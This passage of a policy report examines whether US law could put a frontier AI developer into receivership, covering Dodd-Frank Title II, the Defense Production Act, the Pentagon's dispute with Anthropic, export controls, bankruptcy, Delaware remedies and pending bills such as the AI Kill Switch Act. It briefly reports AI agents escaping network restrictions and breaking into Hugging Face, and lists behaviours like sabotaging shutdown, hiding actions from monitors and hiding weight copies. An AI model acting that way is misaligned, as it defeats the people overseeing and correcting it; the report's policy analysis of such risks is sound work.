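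Silicon Valley Bank is a weak example of Title II's reach because Title II excludes insured banks. Zhang argues that the FDIC could have used Title II for the bank, but notes the exclusion elsewhere in the article. Title II could have reached the bank's parent company, but the run was on the bank itself, which the FDIC already had the power to seize. The bank was also below the $250 billion threshold for a Title I living will, and had filed its living will under a separate FDIC rule for insured banks.

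Credit Suisse is better evidence that officials may not use a finished plan, even for a single troubled bank. Switzerland had prepared a single point of entry plan for Credit Suisse, and a year before the collapse the bank's supervisor called the emergency plans "effective and ready to implement". A later review by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, found that officials could have carried out the plan. Instead, they arranged a merger with the rival bank UBS, with $108 billion of support from the central bank and a government guarantee against some losses. They wanted immediate certainty and worried about how markets would react if bondholders took losses.

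Zhang proposes practising on smaller failures. The article suggests a threshold between $10 billion and $50 billion. At $25 billion, the system would cover at least 85 bank holding companies. The Federal Reserve's record supports the idea that practice helps. The Fed took nine months to create six emergency lending programmes during the 2008 crisis, but in 2020, with those as a model, it launched thirteen in two months.

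Lowering the $250 billion threshold would not be enough to let the FDIC practise using Title II on mid-sized firms, because that threshold determines who must file a living will. Title II has no minimum size, but it requires a finding that the firm's failure would seriously harm financial stability. Congress would have to relax that requirement too, and Title II would then apply to firms that bankruptcy could handle.

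A separate weakness of the liquidation fund is that a company that fails under Title II, unlike an insured bank, may never have paid anything towards its own liquidation. Its surviving competitors pay later, possibly while still recovering from the same crisis. The law partly addresses this by requiring the FDIC to consider lower charges in bad times and higher ones in good times, and by letting the Treasury secretary approve a longer repayment period. A loan repaid by the industry is also arguably different from a bailout. Still, the Treasury has to provide the cash first, and nobody has tested whether the industry would repay a very large loan without a political fight.

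Title II's lack of use does not prove that it has failed, because the FDIC describes it as a back-up for cases that bankruptcy cannot handle safely. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts concludes that the Dodd-Frank Act significantly improved the options for the largest firms, though it sees gaps for mid-sized banks and newer financial businesses. Some scholars believe that living wills make firms safer even if nobody carries them out, because writing one exposes needless complexity. One large bank simplified its operations as a result. Zhang doubts that this effect lasts, since updating an old plan is much easier than writing the first one.

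The Swiss case is the most worrying part of this record for an AI law, because officials facing their first failing AI developer would probably be just as tempted by a sale to a rival.

### Would the power reach an AI developer?

Title II does not cover a frontier AI developer. To be covered, a company must earn at least 85 per cent of its revenue from financial activities, unless it owns a bank or is a financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money by selling access to AI models. Even a developer with a large payments business would be far below 85 per cent if most of its revenue came from AI. Whether a company meets this definition is one of the two questions the court can review, so a judge could stop a Treasury secretary who tried to stretch it, provided the judge ruled within 24 hours.

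If Congress removed only the revenue test from Title II, some of the remaining elements would work well for an AI developer and others would fail.

| Title II element | Result for an AI developer | Could an AI law copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Default or danger of default | Covers a developer that cannot pay its debts, but not a profitable one that is causing grave harm | Only for financial failure |
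| Harm to financial stability | Possible if lenders and data-centre owners rely heavily on the developer | Yes, with a wider definition of harm |
| No private alternative | A rescue by a rival or a foreign buyer could block the takeover | Only with checks on the rescuer |
| Votes by separate bodies | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC are financial specialists | Yes, with AI expertise added |
| Removal of managers and recovery of pay | Works much as it does in finance | Yes |
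| Compulsory liquidation | Rules out returning the company to its owners after repairs | Not as a general rule |
| Charges on the industry | Large financial companies would pay for an AI failure | Difficult with so few AI developers |

The biggest problem is the trigger, which requires a company to be in default or in danger of default. A developer with lease commitments as large as Anthropic's might well threaten financial stability if it went bankrupt. But a safety failure or a control failure at a profitable company would not put it in danger of default, however grave the harm, so Congress would have to write new grounds for both kinds of failure.

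The approval process is the best part to copy. No single official can start a Title II takeover, and the voting bodies have to put their reasons in writing. The court stage needs more changes. A judge can check a company's accounts overnight because accounting rules are well established, but a day is very little time to assess a disputed claim about what an AI model might do. Automatic approval would therefore be riskier for AI. A safer rule would let the government freeze the developer's systems for a few days, and the freeze would end unless the court approved a full takeover in that time.

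Under Title II, the company also learns of the petition before a receiver is appointed. That is usually tolerable in finance, where executives would struggle to move a large loan portfolio in a day. But an insider at an AI developer might copy or delete model weights within hours of learning of it, so a freeze would have to take effect before the company received notice, with the hearing soon afterwards.

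Single point of entry would work quite well for a control failure if the founders held their power through a parent company. The receiver could take over the parent and replace the people in charge while the subsidiary that ran the models kept serving hospitals and other customers. This approach would work badly for a safety failure, because the subsidiary would also keep running the dangerous systems. The new managers could order it to stop, but they would depend on its staff to obey. Title II also lets the FDIC put a subsidiary into receivership, but only if the subsidiary is in default or in danger of default.

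## What can the US government already do to an AI developer?

No federal law provides for the receivership of an AI developer, but officials can put pressure on one in other ways. In 2026 the government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, excluded its models from military systems and used export controls to take two of them off the market. None of this changed who controlled the company. Bankruptcy and corporate law can change who controls a developer, though usually for reasons unrelated to AI.

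### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Congress has widened the definition of national defence several times, and official guidance now covers cyberattacks and pandemics. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains this in its memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

The government mostly uses the Defense Production Act to have its own orders filled first. If a developer is short of chips, for example, officials could make it process the military's requests before those of commercial customers. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats this power as well established. The president can also use the act to force a company to accept a contract, or to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on almost any conditions.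 These powers are much wider on paper, but the government has seldom used them and they are largely untested.

How far the government's powers reach depends on what it demands. Suppose the Pentagon wants an existing model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. The government can argue that only the terms of sale have changed, while the developer can argue that it has never offered anyone the model without those restrictions. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government. The government would find it harder to defend a demand to retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the regulations generally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Forced retraining might also violate the developer's freedom of speech, if training choices count as expression.

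This limit would matter in a safety failure, because the most useful order might be to build something new, such as a safer version of the model or a tool for finding stray copies.

The act's information powers are less drastic but probably more useful. Section 705 lets the president demand information by regulation or subpoena. In 2023, President Biden used it to make developers report on their training runs, their safety tests, and who owned and held the weights of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked Biden's order, but a later president could use the same section to compile the list of weight copies that a receiver would need. That would still be unusual, since the Commerce Department has mostly used the section for one-off surveys of defence-related industries. Biden's demand for continuing reports drew objections from Republicans and industry groups.

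LawAI also describes how the act might slow a developer down. Officials could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met safety conditions, or order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous training run. LawAI considers such uses unlikely. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used priority orders to get more masks and ventilators made, not to restrict production.

According to Rozenshtein, the most recent extension of the Defense Production Act ran through September 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) reports that on 8 October the president announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, the part of the act that subsidises production. The government was still using at least the funding part of the act after September, which suggests that Congress renewed it.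 It is less certain whether the act's powers to compel companies continued on the same terms.

None of these powers lets the government remove a company's managers. The original Defense Production Act also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

The wording of section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to authorizing a takeover. In a proclaimed emergency, it lets the president put a government department in control of radio stations and devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, with compensation for the owners. Computers emit such radiation, so a very literal reading might cover the servers in a data centre. LawAI ranks this among the less promising options. Congress was thinking of radio, and control of the servers would not by itself give the government the passwords or the engineers.

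### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military banned two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, worked under those terms without calling them a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

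That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do for surveillance. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and military contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

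Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to defence. On 3 March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The next morning, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

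Only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under one of the two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It won one and lost the other.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures within weeks and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute in that case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with it. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems, although officials had warned that it might disable Claude during a military operation. The ruling does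 not require the government to keep buying Claude.

The Washington court deferred more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

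The statute in the Washington case defines a supply-chain risk with verbs such as "sabotage", "manipulate" and "deny". The majority decided that these words do not require bad intent, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that a supplier can now count as a risk for openly enforcing its own contract. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

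In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it. The wider ban remained blocked after the September decision because Lin's ruling was still in effect.

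The Pentagon reasonably worries about depending on a supplier that might refuse its requests. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for military operations. But the Pentagon could have addressed that by choosing another supplier, and nobody disputed its right to do so. The measures it chose went much further and, according to unrebutted evidence in the California case, would have cost Anthropic billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

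Even so, Anthropic kept its board, weights and staff. Excluding a developer from government work can push it towards financial failure, but can't stop a dangerous system from running for other customers. If Anthropic can't shut down the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems, even a receiver who replaced its managers would have to ask the Pentagon to do it.

A conservator would probably have more protection from the courts than Hegseth had. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, one of the agencies that dropped Claude, is also the conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government argued that federal law bars courts from interfering with a conservator. Anthropic did not respond to that argument, so Lin's injunction covers the agency but not its actions as conservator.

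### Export controls and the Fable 5 directive

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its version for the public, Fable 5. This took both models off the market, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical data abroad. LawAI notes that the rules' definition of "export" can also include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. A public AI service can't easily tell which of its users are foreign nationals, which is probably why an export rule could cut off Americans' access to Fable 5 as well.

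The restriction was temporary. The Cairo Review cites public reports that Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, had alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards. The government gave no evidence or specifics. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify a broad restriction. Officials, Anthropic and Amazon appear to have improvised the decision, and it is still unclear who has the authority to delay or restrict a model. A takeover law that relied on tips from cloud providers would need someone independent to check the tips, because the providers have their own commercial interests.

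Export controls may be the fastest federal tool for responding to a safety failure, because the Commerce Department can act without going to court first. But they generally don't cover software that a company has already published, so the government cannot use them to recall a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer also keeps the weights and can still run the model internally, although it may need licences for some foreign staff. For example, taking a product off the market would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that got around network restrictions in internal tests.

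### The voluntary review framework

Ten days before the Fable 5 directive, the president issued an executive order on frontier models. It lets developers voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to a model before release for classified testing. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In early August, the administration reportedly finished a framework with the details but did not publish it.

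The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created a de facto licensing system. Its best evidence is OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 after the Fable 5 directive. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and said officials had asked for this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

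The comparison is imperfect, because a developer that refused such a request would not be breaking a licensing law. But a company that has just seen the government take a rival's product off the market has good reason to cooperate. The think tank accepts that the restriction on Mythos may have been legitimate, though it objects to a president using such a power in secret. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

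The review can give officials early warning of a dangerous product and some influence over its release. It would do little about a control failure, because insiders secretly using an unreleased model to gain power would not volunteer it for testing.

### Bankruptcy trustees

Courts can replace a company's managers under general law, and the most familiar way is bankruptcy. In a Chapter 11 case, which usually aims to reorganise the company, the existing managers normally stay in charge under the court's supervision. The court can order the appointment of a trustee to replace them for fraud, incompetence or gross mismanagement, or because a trustee would better serve creditors and shareholders. In Chapter 7, a trustee always takes over and sells the assets. Creditors can force a company into either kind of case if it is generally not paying its debts on time.

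A trustee would control the developer's weights and contracts much as a bank's receiver controls loans. Bankruptcy law also makes it cheaper to leave a long property lease, because it generally limits the landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or 15 per cent of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years. If a developer had ten years left on a data-centre lease at $1 billion a year and the trustee rejected the lease, the landlord's claim for future rent would fall from $10 billion to about $1.5 billion, and the landlord might recover only part of that. The limit applies to leases of real property, so it might not cover a cloud computing contract.

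A bankruptcy trustee works for the creditors, so a sale of the weights would raise the same problem as a bank receiver's duty to get the best price. Regulators can still enforce safety laws during a bankruptcy, and a foreign buyer might need clearance from the committee that reviews foreign investment. The government would find it harder to stop an American buyer with poor security.

### Receivers appointed by federal courts

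A federal court can also appoint a receiver as part of another lawsuit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Trade Commission regularly ask for one when they sue businesses for fraud. In urgent cases, the judge can appoint the receiver before the company learns of the lawsuit, which would help if insiders might copy or delete weights. The court's order sets out the receiver's powers, which can include removing managers and running the business.

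But the agency must first have a valid legal claim. Suppose executives tell investors that their AI agents have never left the company's network, knowing that the agents have broken into a hospital's computers. The SEC could sue for securities fraud and ask for a receiver to stop the executives from destroying evidence. If the executives had told investors the truth about the agents, the SEC would have no fraud case. Even with a valid claim, the judge would want to know why a milder order would not be enough, and the receiver's main task would be to preserve assets, not to make the agents safe.

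Criminal law would help with some control failures. If founders used a model to break into legislators' private messages, prosecutors could charge them, and investigators could seize computers as evidence. But prosecution wouldn't put anyone new in charge of the company, and even founders in jail awaiting trial could normally still vote their shares.

### Delaware courts and charitable assets

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's Court of Chancery has some power over who runs them. If a company's directors or shareholders are too divided to govern it, a shareholder can ask the court to appoint a custodian, even if the company is not in financial trouble. The custodian normally keeps the business going. In 2015, the court ordered a custodian to sell TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders could not agree on how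 to run it. Delaware's supreme court upheld the decision in 2017.

This remedy does not help when the founders agree with each other and hold most of the votes. A creditor or shareholder can also ask for a receiver, but generally only if the company is insolvent. Delaware's attorney general can ask the court to revoke a company's charter for abusing its corporate powers. If the court agrees, it can appoint a receiver to wind up the company. This option could in principle cover a safety failure or a control failure, but it would require a full lawsuit and dissolve the company.

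State attorneys general have more influence over OpenAI because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The foundation must use its assets for its charitable purpose. If it does not, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, can go to court. In a serious case, they could ask a judge to remove the foundation's directors or put a receiver in charge of its assets. Because the foundation appoints OpenAI's board, its new leaders could replace the people running the company without buying or seizing any shares.

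The attorneys general gained further influence when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. To secure their agreement, OpenAI promised that the foundation would keep its power over the board and that directors would put the company's mission first on safety questions. A foundation committee can also halt the release of a model on safety grounds. The attorneys general can press OpenAI to keep these promises, but the committee decides whether to halt a release.

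For a solvent developer whose owners are united, this is probably the closest existing route to a change of control, but it is slow and depends on OpenAI's unusual history as a charity. Anthropic has no charitable parent, so an attorney general would have much weaker grounds to intervene.

### Where the gap lies

| Existing tool | Can it replace the managers? | Financial failure | Safety failure | Control failure |
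|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | No | Subsidies or purchases might help | Reports, and perhaps orders to do other work first | Reports, if insiders answer honestly |
| Supply-chain exclusion | No | Makes it more likely | Protects government systems only | Protects government systems only |
| Export controls | No | No | Can take a model off the market | Little effect on internal use |
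| Voluntary review | No | No | Early warning before a release | No |
| Bankruptcy trustee | Yes | Yes | Only if the company is also in bankruptcy | Only if the company is also in bankruptcy |
| Federal court receiver | Yes | Sometimes, to protect creditors | Only with a separate legal claim, such as fraud | Only with a separate legal claim |
| Delaware court remedies | Yes | Yes, for an insolvent company | In principle, by revoking the charter | Mainly if the owners are deadlocked |
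| State powers over charities | Yes, indirectly, at OpenAI | Only to protect the charity's assets | If the foundation breaches its duties | If the foundation breaches its duties |

Of the possible grounds for receivership, existing law covers financial failure best, although a bankruptcy trustee's purpose is ill-suited to handling dangerous weights. The biggest gap concerns solvent developers whose controlling owners agree with each other. If such a company kept running a dangerous model on its own servers, the Commerce Department could restrict outside access within days and the Pentagon could stop buying from it. But no federal official could put someone else in charge of the weights unless there were fraud or another legal violation to sue over. Some pending bills in Congress would address parts of this gap.

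## What takeover powers have been proposed for AI, and what would trigger them?

The main AI safety bills before Congress would let officials stop a model but would leave existing managers in charge of the company. A few other proposals go much further and would let the government seize model weights or own a developer outright. None of the proposals described here would appoint a receiver, but they are relevant to receivership because each has to define when the government may step in.

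### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers a system if developing it took computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

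These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The department could order them to do so once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
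- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, where the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting access to its own weights without permission.

Only one of these requires anyone to have been hurt, so the department could act fairly early. But it could not act on a forecast alone, because an incident must already have happened.

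An order would take effect at once, and asking for reconsideration would not suspend it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), and inspectors could visit to check that the company had complied. The duty to preserve weights would help a later receiver by forbidding managers to destroy the main asset and the evidence, but it would not stop them from copying the weights.

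The bill's penalties are weak against a rich company determined to carry on. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company with $131 billion on hand, as Anthropic had according to its filing, could pay the maximum fine for almost 18 years.

The bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside an internal OpenAI test. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left once they were inside another company's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase. There may be another gap, because the model was unreleased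 and the bill is aimed at companies that offer their systems to others. This gap is less certain, since OpenAI sells other large models and the definition of a covered system does not mention release.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. He will then join the House Democratic leadership, so the idea is likely to return even if this bill fails.

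### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would give a similar power to the secretary of commerce. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it would let the secretary act before any harm occurred, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", and restrict a model's development or internal use as well as its release. Export controls mostly cannot restrict development or internal use.

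The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of the ways the bill lists, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

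The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

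Courts could not review a provisional order unless the company raised a constitutional claim. A developer's main product could therefore be off the market for about six weeks before a judge heard its other objections. A court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

The FRONTIER Act is also better designed for a company that tries to evade an order. An order would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the company's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped them. Fines could reach $10 million a day, but the threat of up to 10 years in prison for an executive who wilfully broke the order is probably a stronger deterrent.

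Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that section. This would make a receivership law harder to write, because it would have to include that reference for a receiver to pause a lab's models on those grounds. The same requirement could also complicate an order under the Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both bills as introduced.

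Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go to court before blocking a model. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, after the company had circulated it in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

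*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that, under Anthropic's draft bill, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model running. Dodd-Frank takes nearly the opposite approach to a failing financial company. The judge has 24 hours to rule, and the government wins if the judge misses that deadline.

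Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court requirement, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He compared the requirement to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that some AI failures are irreversible, so the government should take the model down first and argue later. He also notes that under the workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without notice.

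Mowshowitz has the better argument about a short pause, because losing a few days does limited harm and the company can recover. The argument is much weaker for a takeover, because engineers may resign and customers may leave within weeks, and a court cannot give the owners back the company they had. Anthropic's strict court test would suit appointing a receiver better than pausing a model.

Anthropic has promised to revise the part of its draft that would override state laws. According to Hashim, the leaked draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. That might block part of the Delaware route to changing who runs a developer.

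In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of some unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. They had not published a text, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that they had not settled how much power the government would get. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

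Other bills have since superseded those talks. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two more proposals from the first week of December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act from a bipartisan group of three House members. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None had become law by 4 December.

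A licence requirement could eventually provide a legal basis for receivership, because Congress could make developers accept a possible takeover as a condition of the licence, as banks do.

### Seizing the weights or owning the company

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model law that would have created a federal agency for advanced AI. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, the law included emergency powers against imminent threats. In an emergency, the president could have seized a developer's model weights.

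Seizing the weights would go further than an order to stop, because the government would no longer depend on the managers to keep the weights safe. If it had found every copy, the government could keep the weights from others. But without the developer's chips and staff, it could not keep the model running for a hospital. Seizure therefore suits a safety failure in which the model should not run at all, and helps little when the country needs the model to keep working under different management.

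Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill in 2025 (S. 2938) that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and develop options for overseeing superintelligent AI, including "potential nationalization". The bill would not itself allow the government to nationalise anything. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

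In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders argued more directly for public ownership. They proposed a financial trigger, saying the government should nationalise OpenAI or Anthropic if investors give up on the company. Acting at that point is appealing because a collapsing company is cheap, its owners have little left to defend, and the alternative may be a sale to a rival that is already too powerful.

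The proposal's premise that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months also counts against permanent ownership. If it is right, a government that bought a failed lab would soon own an outdated model unless it kept paying for new ones. Private investors would have left because those costs were too high. The government might still accept them for research or national security, but it would be starting a large spending programme, and voters would learn little about the eventual bill from the low purchase price. A temporary receivership would give Congress time to decide whether it wanted such a programme.

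The pending bills come closest to providing for a receiver in their enforcement clauses. The Kill Switch Act would let the attorney general sue for "appropriate relief" when a company broke the law. The FRONTIER Act would let a court issue any order "requiring compliance". If a company ignored a shutdown order, the government would have the valid legal claim it needs to ask a federal court for a receiver. A judge would probably try an injunction and contempt fines first. Congress could remove much of the doubt by naming receivership as a possible remedy and saying when a court should use it.

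### Can an AI developer be too big to fail?

A company is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels forced to rescue it. The phrase usually refers to banks, and a serious objection to applying it to AI developers is that they are not leveraged like banks. Leverage, the use of borrowed money, makes small losses dangerous. A bank with capital worth 6 per cent of its assets is insolvent once it loses slightly more than that. A lab with $100 billion of assets and $20 billion of debt could lose almost 80 per cent of its assets and remain solvent. Its shareholders would be much poorer, but they could not start a run by asking for their money back.

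The reply is that other companies depend on the lab, and some of them have borrowed heavily. Suppose a data-centre owner spends $10 billion on a site for the lab, $8 billion of it borrowed. The lab promises to pay $1.5 billion a year, and the owner needs $1 billion of that for loan payments. If the lab fails and the next tenant pays only $750 million a year, the owner cannot pay its lenders in full. None of this borrowing would appear in the lab's own accounts.

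Whether such losses would spread depends on who made the loans. Pension funds and other long-term investors can absorb a loss over many years, but a bank that funds itself with deposits may not be able to. A regulator would therefore need to know who had lent to the lab's suppliers, not just the size of the lab's commitments, to judge how dangerous a bankruptcy would be.

Customers also depend on developers, some more than others. A firm that uses a model to draft emails might switch to a competitor in an afternoon, but a hospital that has spent a year testing one model for patient care cannot switch that quickly. If one developer shut down, the others may also not have enough spare chips to serve everyone at once.

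These are good reasons to keep a failed lab's service running for a time and to manage its contracts carefully, but not to protect its shareholders or keep the company alive indefinitely. In banking, a bridge bank can protect customers while the owners lose everything. If the law allowed the same for AI developers, calling one "too big to fail" would be much less worrying.

### What could take the place of a capital ratio?

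Outsiders can check a bank's capital ratio, which often worsens gradually enough for regulators to respond in stages, though it did not at Silicon Valley Bank. No single number could cover financial, safety and control failures at an AI developer. The table compares some candidate triggers.

| Possible trigger | Can an outsider measure it? | Delay | How could the developer manipulate it? | Likely error |
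|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial:** cash and contracted income compared with payments due | Yes, from accounts and contracts | Weeks | Move leases to an affiliate, or count doubtful contracts | Condemns a growing company that can still raise money |
| **Financial:** missed payments | Yes | Often too late for an orderly sale | Pay the most visible creditors first | Mistakes a disputed bill for a failure |
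| **Safety:** deaths or damage | Yes, eventually | The harm has already happened | Dispute the cause | Blames the model for someone else's act |
| **Safety:** results of dangerous-capability tests | Partly, as there is no agreed scale | Days or weeks | Choose easy tests or a lenient tester | Condemns a capable model with good safeguards |
| **Safety:** an agent enters a system without permission | Yes, if the records are complete | Hours to months | Describe the incident as a test | Treats a harmless mistake as an escape |
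| **Safety:** failure to carry out a stop order | Yes | Depends on an earlier order | Hide a copy and report compliance | Mistakes a technical fault for defiance |
| **Control:** missing or altered usage records | Yes, if an outsider holds a copy | Days | Use approved accounts for a false purpose | Mistakes an outage for a cover-up |
| **Control:** refusal to admit examiners | Yes | Almost none | Admit them but restrict what they see | Punishes a genuine legal dispute |

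Financial failure is the easiest trigger to measure. A regulator could compare a lab's cash and contracted income for the next 12 months with the payments due in that period. The result depends heavily on the period chosen. Comparing Anthropic's cash with all its compute commitments makes the company look alarmingly short of money, because it leaves out all future income and counts bills not due for years. A 12-month measure is fairer, though it can miss a large payment due in month 13.

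Even the 12-month figure needs careful definitions. A chip supplier might invest $5 billion in a lab that has promised to spend that sum on the supplier's chips. The lab's cash would rise at first, but the money would already be committed. Examiners would need to see the contracts, because the reported balance alone could mislead them.

Deaths and property damage are the obvious measures of a safety failure. A higher threshold makes a needless intervention less likely, but it also lets a company have several smaller incidents without triggering one. The more basic problem with a threshold based on past harm is that a pause may no longer help by the time anyone has counted the damage.

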